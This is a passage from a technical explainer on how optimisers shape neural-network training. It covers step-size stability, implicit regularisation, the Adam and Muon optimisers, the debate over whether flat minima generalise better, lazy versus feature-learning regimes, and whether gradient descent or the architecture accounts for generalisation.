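to the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a feature of strength 1 in a network with two pathways of 20 layers, the value is 20 if one pathway carries everything and about 10.7 if they share it equally. The first arrangement becomes unstable when η exceeds 0.1, while the second remains stable up to about 0.187. In the simulations at step sizes between these limits, one pathway first took over, and then oscillations moved part of the feature to the other until the sharpness fell to 2/η.

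The sum of the pathways is the same in both arrangements, so the network computes the same function with a different internal organisation. Sharing reduces the sharpness only in pathways with more than two layers. Kim and Lee saw the same transition in a small nonlinear network with two pathways of three layers, but have not shown it in large networks.

### Finite steps and minibatch noise

Step size also matters below the stability threshold. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found that gradient descent follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss more closely than it follows gradient flow on the original. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) writes the modified loss for one step as

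L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

The extra term comes from the difference between a gradient step and gradient flow, as the quadratic example shows. With ηS = 0.1, one gradient step multiplies x by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow on the original loss multiplies x by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, while flow on the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003.

In the two-weight network, the penalty is (η/4)(w₁w₂ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²). For a given error, it is smaller when the weights are closer to equal, so finite steps push them towards equality. The penalty is zero when the error is zero.

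Barrett and Dherin report that this effect steers training towards flat minima with low test error. But Cohen and colleagues find that, while training is stable, gradient flow on the modified loss follows gradient descent only slightly better than ordinary gradient flow does, and that it fails at the edge of stability. On the quadratic loss, for example, the modified flow always shrinks x smoothly, even at step sizes where the real updates oscillate and diverge. The analysis also assumes a smooth loss, as *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) acknowledges, but ReLU networks have kinks.

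Minibatch SGD computes each gradient from a random batch B:

θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ).

Each SGD step carries an implicit penalty on the squared length of its own batch's gradient. Averaged over batches, this squared length equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the gradient between batches. SGD therefore has some tendency to move towards parameter values where the batch gradients agree, even after the full gradient has reached zero.

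Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples, both with input 1, and targets 1.1 and 0.9. Full-batch gradient descent stops once w₁w₂ = 1. SGD with one example per batch keeps moving because each example still has an error of about 0.1. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies w₁² − w₂² by roughly 0.9999, so the difference halves in about 6,000 updates. The weights drift along the curve towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while the average loss barely changes. If both targets were 1, the noise would vanish at every solution and the drift would stop.

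Cohen and colleagues note that existing theories of SGD's average path apply only in limiting cases, such as very small steps with the loss already near zero. Other researchers have described a version of the edge of stability for minibatches, but nobody has yet derived a central flow for SGD.

### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Momentum adds up past gradients, giving less weight to older ones. With g for the current gradient estimate, the standard "heavy ball" rule is

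m ← βm + g, θ ← θ − ηm.

With β = 0.9, a constant gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per update as it would without momentum, while gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel. On the quadratic loss, momentum raises the stability threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η. Plain gradient descent would need a step size of 10η to match the long-run speed, which would lower its threshold to 0.2/η, so momentum is stable at up to 19 times the curvature.

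Adam keeps running averages of both the gradient and its square, separately for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After t updates, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first update, m̂/√v̂ is the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero slope moves by almost exactly η. With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the two-weight network from (0.5, 1) to (0.55, 1.025), while one step of Adam moves it to (0.6, 1.1). AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied directly to the weights.

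Adaptive optimisers have their own edge of stability, which depends on the curvature after they have rescaled each weight. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that its oscillations also steer it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. Adaptive optimisers also change the implicit penalty from finite steps. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the penalty involves the sum of the absolute slopes, and Adam typically makes this sum harder to reduce.

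Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It accumulates gradients G in a momentum matrix M and then replaces M's singular values with 1:

M ← μM + G = UΣVᵀ, W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Here Σ contains the singular values, and U and V contain the corresponding directions. Every direction present in M therefore gets an equally large update, however weak its gradient. This also affects which features a network learns first.

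Computing U and V exactly is slow for large matrices, so Muon approximates UVᵀ. It first divides M by its Frobenius norm and then applies the same polynomial several times, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. Each application changes a singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Normalisation and the usual five iterations turn singular values of 3 and 0.01 into about 0.70 and 1.16. The result is only roughly orthogonal, but the two values now differ by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 300.

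Several very large language models were trained with Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) without a spike in the loss, using a version of Muon with an added safeguard for the attention layers. The model's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses a version that optimises each attention head separately, according to Kimi (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for some parts, including the token embeddings and the output layer. Its version of Muon runs ten iterations, with different coefficients in the last two to bring the singular values closer to 1.

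### Different optimisers, different margins

On separable data, gradient descent approaches the separator with the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm of the weights. Other optimisers can favour a different norm and so approach a different separator. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with one training example, the diagonal matrix A with entries 2 and 1. The model's score is the sum of the entrywise products of A and the weight matrix W.

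From zero weights, every gradient step is a multiple of A, so gradient descent keeps the entries of W in the ratio 2:1. This maximises the score for a given Frobenius norm. Muon with exact orthogonalisation adds a multiple of the identity matrix at each step, so the ratio is 1:1, which maximises the score for a given spectral norm (the largest singular value). Earlier researchers proved that this version of Muon also favours the spectral margin on separable data in general.

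Wu and colleagues prove that the practical version of Muon eventually loses this preference. This version divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then applies a polynomial a fixed number of times. As the loss goes to zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the matrix entering the polynomial has tiny singular values. Each iteration multiplies them by about 3.4445, and five iterations multiply them by about 485. Because their ratios stay the same, the update becomes an ordinary gradient step, and training approaches the Frobenius separator, as gradient descent does.

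Removing ε is not enough to restore the spectral preference. With one iteration of a simpler polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, the ratio in the example becomes about 1.57, which is optimal for neither norm. Wu and colleagues show that this polynomial recovers the spectral separator if the number of iterations grows logarithmically during training. For the usual polynomial, their guarantee also requires ε to change with the gradient.

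The theorem applies to linear models in a limit that ordinary training is unlikely to reach. For logistic loss without momentum, with default settings and examples of norm at most 1, its sufficient condition holds only for step sizes up to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient must also fall well below 10⁻⁹ before Muon's five iterations become nearly linear. The result corrects a claim about Muon's eventual bias, but it does not show that Muon behaves like gradient descent when training a language model.

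### Do flat minima generalise better?

Large steps and minibatch noise both tend to favour flat minima, and many researchers have suggested that this is why trained networks generalise. The idea goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. Around a flat minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, so describing the weights takes fewer digits. By the minimum-description-length argument, a solution with a shorter description should be less likely to overfit.

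The idea also led to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. SAM first takes a step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. It often improves test accuracy on images.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the main objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing the function. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) have a sharpness of 2 and (100, 0.01) about 10,000, yet both give the same test error on any data. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not help. They prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights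 are all zero.

One reply is to combine sharpness with the size of the weights, as some generalisation bounds do. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that this combination is harder to manipulate, because simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. Another is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines such a measure and uses a model of minibatch noise to derive that SGD tends towards minima that are flat by this measure. The paper acknowledges that the estimate used in its experiments is not exactly invariant.

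Flatter minima do not always generalise better, even when sharpness is measured in ways that rescaling cannot change. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. For each of ten random seeds, all versions had the same starting weights and data order. The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima by two such measures but generalised better. Among the networks without regularisation, flatness did correlate strongly with a smaller gap between training and test performance.

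A simpler experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Random labels raised it much more. A sharp minimum can therefore result from memorisation or from a task that needs a precise boundary.

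A narrower version of the claim holds in some settings. Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make it flatter than some minimum. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) ask whether the flattest solutions generalise. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) and study networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on only a few input directions. For ReLU networks with n training examples, they identify a class of solutions that generalise badly and whose trace, even after the best rescaling, is larger than the minimum by a factor of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. Every solution close to the minimum trace generalises if the targets also have little noise and come from a sum of functions, each of a single input direction, that the network can approximate well.

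Whether flatness leads to good generalisation depends on the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the first, flatness guarantees generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness find such solutions. In the third, such solutions also exist, but the algorithms still generalise, so something other than flatness must be contributing. Vardhan and colleagues, who use Gaussian inputs, point out that the counterexample of Wen and colleagues uses inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1.

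Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives an easily checked counterexample. Its inputs also have entries of +1 and −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. One network memorises the training set with a separate hidden unit for every example, and another has one unit for each of the four possible patterns of the first two entries. In both networks, exactly one unit is on for each training example, with the same activity and the same size of output weight, so the two Hessians have the same trace.

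However, the weights have very different norms. With 20 input entries, 1,000 training examples and every active unit at activity 1, the squared norm is 382,000 for the memorising network and 16 for the other. But the memorising network is flatter when measured by the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.022 compared with about 1. This is because it spreads its curvature over 1,000 separate directions, whereas examples that share a unit add their curvature in the same direction.

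Harwani also tested the claim on small transformers learning addition modulo 97 or 113. In this task, networks can fit the training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Training with SAM alone produced much flatter networks that still only memorised. Networks trained with weight decay alone did generalise, and adding SAM made them generalise up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, so the saving in computation was at most about a factor of two.

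## How hidden features form, and in what order

Two networks with the same architecture and data can reach the same low loss in different ways. In one, the hidden units keep almost the same features they had at random initialisation, and training mainly changes how the output combines them. In the other, training builds new hidden features, often one at a time. The size of the starting weights can decide which happens, and the optimiser can change the order in which features appear.

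### The tangent kernel

A gradient step on one example also changes the output on other inputs, because all inputs pass through the same weights. Suppose the network has a single output and the loss is half the squared error. On an example with input x′ and target y′, the error is e = f(x′) − y′ and the gradient is e∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The step therefore changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′). To first order, the output on any other input x changes by

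−ηe K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function K is the tangent kernel, or neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the same weights strongly affect both outputs in the same direction.

In the small ReLU network used above to illustrate backpropagation, the training example was (1, 2) and the error was 1. The kernel between (1, 2) and the new input (2, 1) is 18.25, so a step with η = 0.01 should lower the output on the new input by 0.1825. The actual step lowers it from 4 to about 3.819, a drop of 0.181. The whole effect comes through the second hidden unit, because the first is off for the training example.

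With m training examples and gradient flow, the contributions add up:

df(x)/dt = −(1/m) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact, but K depends on every weight and so generally changes throughout training. K is also random because the starting weights are random, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

### Lazy training

The equation becomes easy to solve if the kernel hardly changes. In the two-weight network, the slopes of the output are (w₂x, w₁x), so

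K(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′.

With input 1 and target 1, gradient flow from (10, 0) ends at about (10.0005, 0.1). The first weight and the hidden activity grow by only 0.005%, and K(1, 1) rises from 100 to 100.02. From (0.1, 0.1), the flow ends at (1, 1). Both weights and the hidden activity grow tenfold, and K(1, 1) grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.

The first run is an example of the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. That model is the first-order expansion of the output around the starting weights θ₀:

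f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Around (10, 0), the expansion is 10w₂x. It fits the example at w₂ = 0.1, almost exactly where training the real network ends. Around (0.1, 0.1), gradient descent on the expansion would end at (5.05, 5.05), but with those weights the real network returns 25.5x instead of x.

Lazy training with squared error is therefore ordinary least squares, with the slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the inputs, and it ends at the solution closest to the starting weights.

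The kernel also determines the order of learning. Its values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix, and the error along each of the matrix's eigenvectors shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. By the time an error with eigenvalue 10 has shrunk to 1% of its original size, one with eigenvalue 0.1 is still at 95%. For common architectures, the kernel's spectrum is strongly biased towards simple functions, according to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

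*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how proofs that wide networks train lazily first assume a stable kernel and show that the weights then move only a little. They then show that in a wide enough network such small movements keep the kernel stable, which justifies the assumption, though the argument can look circular. Lazy training and training only the last layer on top of random features both keep the features fixed, but the text notes that lazy training is more flexible because the tangent kernel also includes slopes with respect to the hidden weights.

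*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* argues that if the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result. This is the main objection to the lazy regime as a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues add that linearised models often need more data than real networks do. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that when the initial kernel suits the task badly, feature learning can reduce the data needed by adapting the kernel to the target. However, Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, happens close to the lazy regime.

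### What decides the regime

In the two-weight network, the size of the starting weights determined the regime. Multiplying the output by a constant α has a similar effect, because with a large α, small weight changes can fit the targets. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 ReLU units learns to imitate one with three. With α = 0.1, the hidden weights grew substantially and clustered around the directions of the three units. With α = 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

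The width of the network matters through the factor c in

f(x) = c Σᵢ aᵢReLU(wᵢ · x),

where the sum runs over n hidden units. With c = 1/√n, random contributions of both signs add up to an output of ordinary size. Training can push all n contributions in the same direction, so to change the output by 1, each weight needs to change only by an amount of order 1/√n. With 10,000 units that is about 1%, and it goes to zero as the width grows. With c = 1/n, each weight has to change by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is, so the hidden features change too. The step size must then grow with the width to compensate for the smaller gradients.

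Infinitely wide networks can train lazily or learn features, depending on the scaling. Early studies of these networks used the first scaling and found lazy training. Later researchers used the second, found feature learning, and extended the approach to deep networks in a scheme called the maximal update parameterisation.

The relative size of the layers' starting weights also matters, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum of training behaviours that depend on it. Hidden activity can change even when the kernel is stable. If the two-weight network starts from (0, 10) instead of (10, 0), the kernel is the same and stays just as constant, but training now mostly changes the first weight, and the hidden activity goes from 0 to 0.1x.

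### Strongest patterns first

Deep linear networks that start with small weights learn in stages. The stages depend on the input–output correlation matrix of the data, (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Each of its singular directions pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved gradient flow for such networks. In the simplest case, the input entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the starting weights are balanced and aligned with the singular directions. The directions then do not affect one another. With two layers, the amount σ that the network has learned of a direction follows

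dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

The output w₁w₂ of the two-weight network obeys the same equation when the weights are equal, with s = 1. The factor s − σ is the remaining error. The factor 2σ is the kernel value w₁² + w₂², which is tiny at first, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

A direction is half learned at time ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s), which is roughly proportional to 1/s. From σ₀ = 0.001, a direction with s = 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. At time 1.61, the stronger direction is 99% learned and the weaker one only 2.4%. The loss therefore drops, stays almost level for a while and then drops again. During each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some directions would still lower the loss. The rank of the learned map rises by one at each drop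 if all the singular values are different.

With L layers the equation becomes

dσ/dt = Lσ^(2 − 2/L)(s − σ),

which makes the plateaus more sensitive to the starting weights. Reducing σ₀ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the wait with two layers but makes it about ten times as long with three.

The assumption of aligned weights is less restrictive than it looks, because small starting weights tend to align with the singular directions early in training, as Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) note in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. But the weights must start small. If the first layer starts as 10 times the identity matrix and the second as zeros, training is lazy for targets of ordinary size. The error then shrinks roughly as e^(−100t) in every direction, so no direction is learned first.

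### Simplicity bias in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. Researchers call this simplicity bias, a name they also use for the separate tendency of networks with random weights to compute simple functions. In 2019, Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could largely explain a nonlinear network's predictions early in SGD training. The network learned more complex functions later, as *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

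*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one explanation of why fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks learn simpler functions first. Here, a function is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, convolutional filters or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence). Training passes near a series of saddle points, and the function becomes more complex after each one. The paper distinguishes two causes of these stages. Differences in strength between patterns in the data lead to low-rank weights, while differences between the units' starting weights lead to sparse weights, with only some units in use.

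For deep ReLU networks, the theory so far covers mainly the first stage. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero when it starts from small weights. They proved that in the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large in layer 16. Deeper layers therefore start out close to rank 1, but this does not determine what happens at later saddles.

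### Muon learns all directions at once

Muon sets the singular values of each update to about 1, which removes the differences in speed that make gradient descent learn strong directions first. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses exact singular values and no momentum. In the two-layer linear network, starting from almost zero, each layer grows at the same constant speed in every direction until that direction's error is gone. The product of the two layers is then

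σ(t) = min(t², s).

Directions with s = 4 and s = 1 grow together until time 1, when the weaker one is complete. The stronger one is complete at time 2. Training has no plateaus, because near a saddle the gradient shrinks but the update does not. Dragutinović and colleagues credit the underlying theorem to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025).

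They prove a similar result for a simplified transformer layer with several attention heads. From small starting weights, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while the spectral version learns them all at the same time. In a simulation where the task needed only two of the 20 heads, gradient descent activated two and spectral descent activated all of them.

To see whether real networks behave similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one added pixel. The pixel's position identified the digit, so the network could fit the training data using either the pixel or the digit's shape. They used cross-entropy loss, batches of 64 images and the full version of Muon. To find out which cue a network relied on, they tested it on images where the two disagreed, such as a 3 with the pixel for a 2.

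With SGD, the network relied almost entirely on the shape of the digit for much of training before the pixel began to matter. With Muon, the pixel mattered much earlier. By the end, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still favored the digit when trained for 100 passes instead of 10.

Both networks nevertheless represented both cues. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either the digit or the pixel's position from the conflicting images. The optimiser had changed how much each cue influenced the output, which testing only for a feature's presence would have missed.

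### Shared rules and separate solutions

The order of learning can also affect whether a network finds a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this in a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the correct output depended only on the number. Each source had its own input layer and each destination its own output layer, but all shared one 64 × 64 hidden matrix.

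The training data contained only 14 of the 49 possible pairings, two for each source. A network could fit them by learning one shared representation of the four numbers or by learning each pairing separately. SGD and spectral descent both reached near-zero training error. SGD also gave the right outputs on the 35 pairings it had not seen, while spectral descent mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, as the shared solution requires, and the other network's effective rank was much higher. (Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses substantially.)

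An earlier analysis by Saxe and colleagues explains SGD's success. A hidden direction used by many pairings receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than one used by a single pairing. Gradient descent from small weights therefore fits the data with the shared solution before the separate ones have grown much. Spectral descent removes the shared direction's speed advantage.

The transformer experiment used sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers with a fixed skip. With a skip of 2, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer networks, with two attention heads per layer, on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on a skip of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD network relied mainly on one head, while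 the Muon network used both more equally. The result was the same with three or four heads per layer, and with −1 as the unseen skip.

But SGD succeeded only under narrow conditions. It too failed on the unseen skip when the researchers replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's activity) or added ordinary hidden layers between the attention layers. Large language models generally use all three. SGD also struggled with smaller heads. Adam and AdamW failed in the original setting, so the problem is not specific to Muon.

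The proposed explanation, that Muon spreads related skips across separate heads, is also incomplete, because Muon still failed when each layer had only one head. Showing Muon the skips gradually did not help. AdamW learned the unseen skip when the researchers switched on the network's weights one head at a time, although this depended heavily on the step size. That supports the idea that the order in which parts of the network develop can matter.

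### Rare facts

Learning everything at the same speed helps when the training data contain many unrelated facts, some of them rare. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the facts about the common people almost perfectly. On facts about the rare people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam.

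Their explanation treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps a vector for each question to a vector for its answer. The gradient is then a sum of matrices, one for each fact. At the start of training, a fact that appears 100 times as often as another contributes a term 100 times as large. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction, and Muon updates all the facts by nearly the same amount.

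Wang and colleagues study a one-layer model with such vectors and two groups of facts that differ in frequency. They prove that Muon learns all the facts almost equally well. After one step of gradient descent that is large enough for the model to learn the fact it learns best, the probability of the correct answer for the fact it learns worst goes to zero as the number of facts grows. With a simplified version of Adam, the result depends on how the vectors encode the facts.

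Another experiment supports the link with memory. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight language model on web text, varying which matrices were trained with Muon and which with Adam. After 10,000 updates, the loss on held-out text was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the matrices that earlier research associates with stored facts gave 3.59, nearly the full improvement. Using it only for the matrices that determine which positions a head reads from gave 3.89.

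Speeds can also differ when all the facts are equally common. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case in a simplified transformer that has to combine a subject and a relation, such as France and capital, into an answer. If there are 64 subjects and 16 relations, each relation appears in four times as many examples as each subject. Under gradient flow, learning to use the subject takes about √(64/16) = 2 times as long as learning to use the relation. Under the spectral version, the two times are roughly equal.

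Li and colleagues note that these results are compatible with the routing experiment. Their facts come from the same distribution in training and testing, so the network only has to learn all of them, and equal speed helps it do that. In the routing task, the network had to apply a common rule to combinations missing from the training data, and equal speed can make that harder.

### Small batches partly restore the order

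The theorem about equal speeds assumes exact gradients. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that batch noise can bring back the strongest-first order. Suppose the true gradients along two directions are 0.2 and 0.1. Spectral descent keeps only their signs, so it moves equally far along both. If the batch adds noise with standard deviation 1 to each gradient, the signs are often wrong. The average update is then about 0.16 in the first direction and 0.08 in the second, almost the same ratio as the true gradients.

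For a two-layer linear network with strong noise that shrinks along with the loss, the average growth follows, up to a change in the speed of time,

dσ/dt = √σ(s − σ).

This order is weaker than under gradient flow. Starting from σ₀ = 0.001, when a direction with s = 4 is half learned, one with s = 1 is 0.8% learned under gradient flow, 19% under noisy spectral descent and 100% under exact spectral descent. Under noisy spectral descent, the order is stronger in deeper networks.

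Jacobs and Burkholz also trained transformers with Muon at different batch sizes. On ImageNet, larger batches gave weights of higher effective rank and tended to give lower accuracy. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed step size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182, though this was more than the chance variation between runs. These ranks describe the final weights, so they do not directly show in what order the networks learned.

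Using batches does not always restore the order either. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches in all three of their experiments and still saw the drawbacks of equal speed. In the routing task, every batch contained one example of each permitted pairing, which probably kept the noise low. Their results may therefore depend on batch size, but nobody has repeated the experiments across a range of batch sizes.

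### When learning simple things first misleads

Learning the strongest pattern first helps if that pattern still holds on new data. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this by varying the brightness of the added pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without it, but when the pixel was bright, Muon did better because SGD learned the pixel first. A single pixel is arguably always a simpler cue than the shape of a digit, so the strength of each cue in the data mattered here, rather than its simplicity.

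In an extreme case, a network can ignore everything except the simplest cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they scrambled some of the features and measured how well the network ranked examples of one class above those of the other. The score stayed at a perfect 1.00 when they scrambled all the complex features, but fell to about 0.5, which is chance, when they scrambled only the simplest one. They found the effect across several architectures and optimisers.

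The gradient helps explain this, because every weight's slope includes the remaining error as a factor. Once a simple feature fits the training data, little error is left to drive the learning of other features. The problem also occurs in lazy training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links misleading shortcuts to the kernel's largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions the network learns fastest.

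More data can help if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels, where the total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut is wrong on 5% of the examples, and a rule that is always right takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the better rule gives the shorter total after about 3,500 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the paper found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this trade-off predicts. If the shortcut is right on every training example, it needs no corrections, and more data of the same kind will not give the better rule the shorter total.

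## How much of the result is due to gradient descent

Gradient descent from small weights tends to learn strong and simple patterns first, which may be why trained networks generalise. But networks with random weights also tend to compute simple functions, even before training. If most weight settings that fit the data generalise well, almost any method of finding one would work, and gradient descent would explain little of why trained networks generalise.

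### Two explanations of generalisation

The usual explanation for why deep networks generalise is that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that do. Gal Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents this belief as the motivation for research on implicit bias, including the proofs about norms and margins. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative, the volume hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly, so almost any search ends at one that generalises well.

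"Space" needs a definition, because multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU classifier by 10 leaves its answers unchanged, and the fitting weights therefore stretch to infinity. Researchers choose a probability distribution P for random weights and consider

E[test error(θ) | training error(θ) = 0], with θ drawn from P.

One way to estimate how much gradient descent contributes is to compare the average test error of random networks that happen to fit the training data with that of networks trained with SGD. If the two are close, the architecture explains most of the result. If SGD does much better, the optimiser contributes something too. The random networks could also do far better than chance but much worse than SGD, in which case the architecture and the optimiser would each explain part of the result.

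### Guess and Check

A procedure called Guess and Check estimates this average directly. It draws all the weights at random, and redraws all of them until the network classifies every training example correctly. The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of examples. For example, random answers match 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

Chiang and colleagues therefore used training sets of only 2 to 32 images from two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Their network was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Some settings of these weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images, so the architecture does not rule out bad solutions. Guess and Check still reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

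In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar normalised losses. They normalised each layer before computing the loss because scaling up the weights of a network that fits the training data lowers its cross-entropy. In the slides of a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they explain that SGD would do much better without matching the losses, because most of the networks found by guessing have higher losses. But SGD may help by finding networks with lower normalised loss, and the matching removes that advantage.

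Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, in the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

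Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs, which make the gradient of the logistic loss almost zero once the network fits the labels. Training practically stops soon after that. Guess and Check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of this network does not change which class gets the higher output.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already made no training errors. Further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions that SGD reaches must therefore make up only a small part of the weights that fit the training data, at least with so few examples. This contradicts the claim that the optimiser hardly matters. Still, a random network that matches 16 training labels classifies 82.8% of test examples correctly, which is far better than chance.

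### Larger training sets

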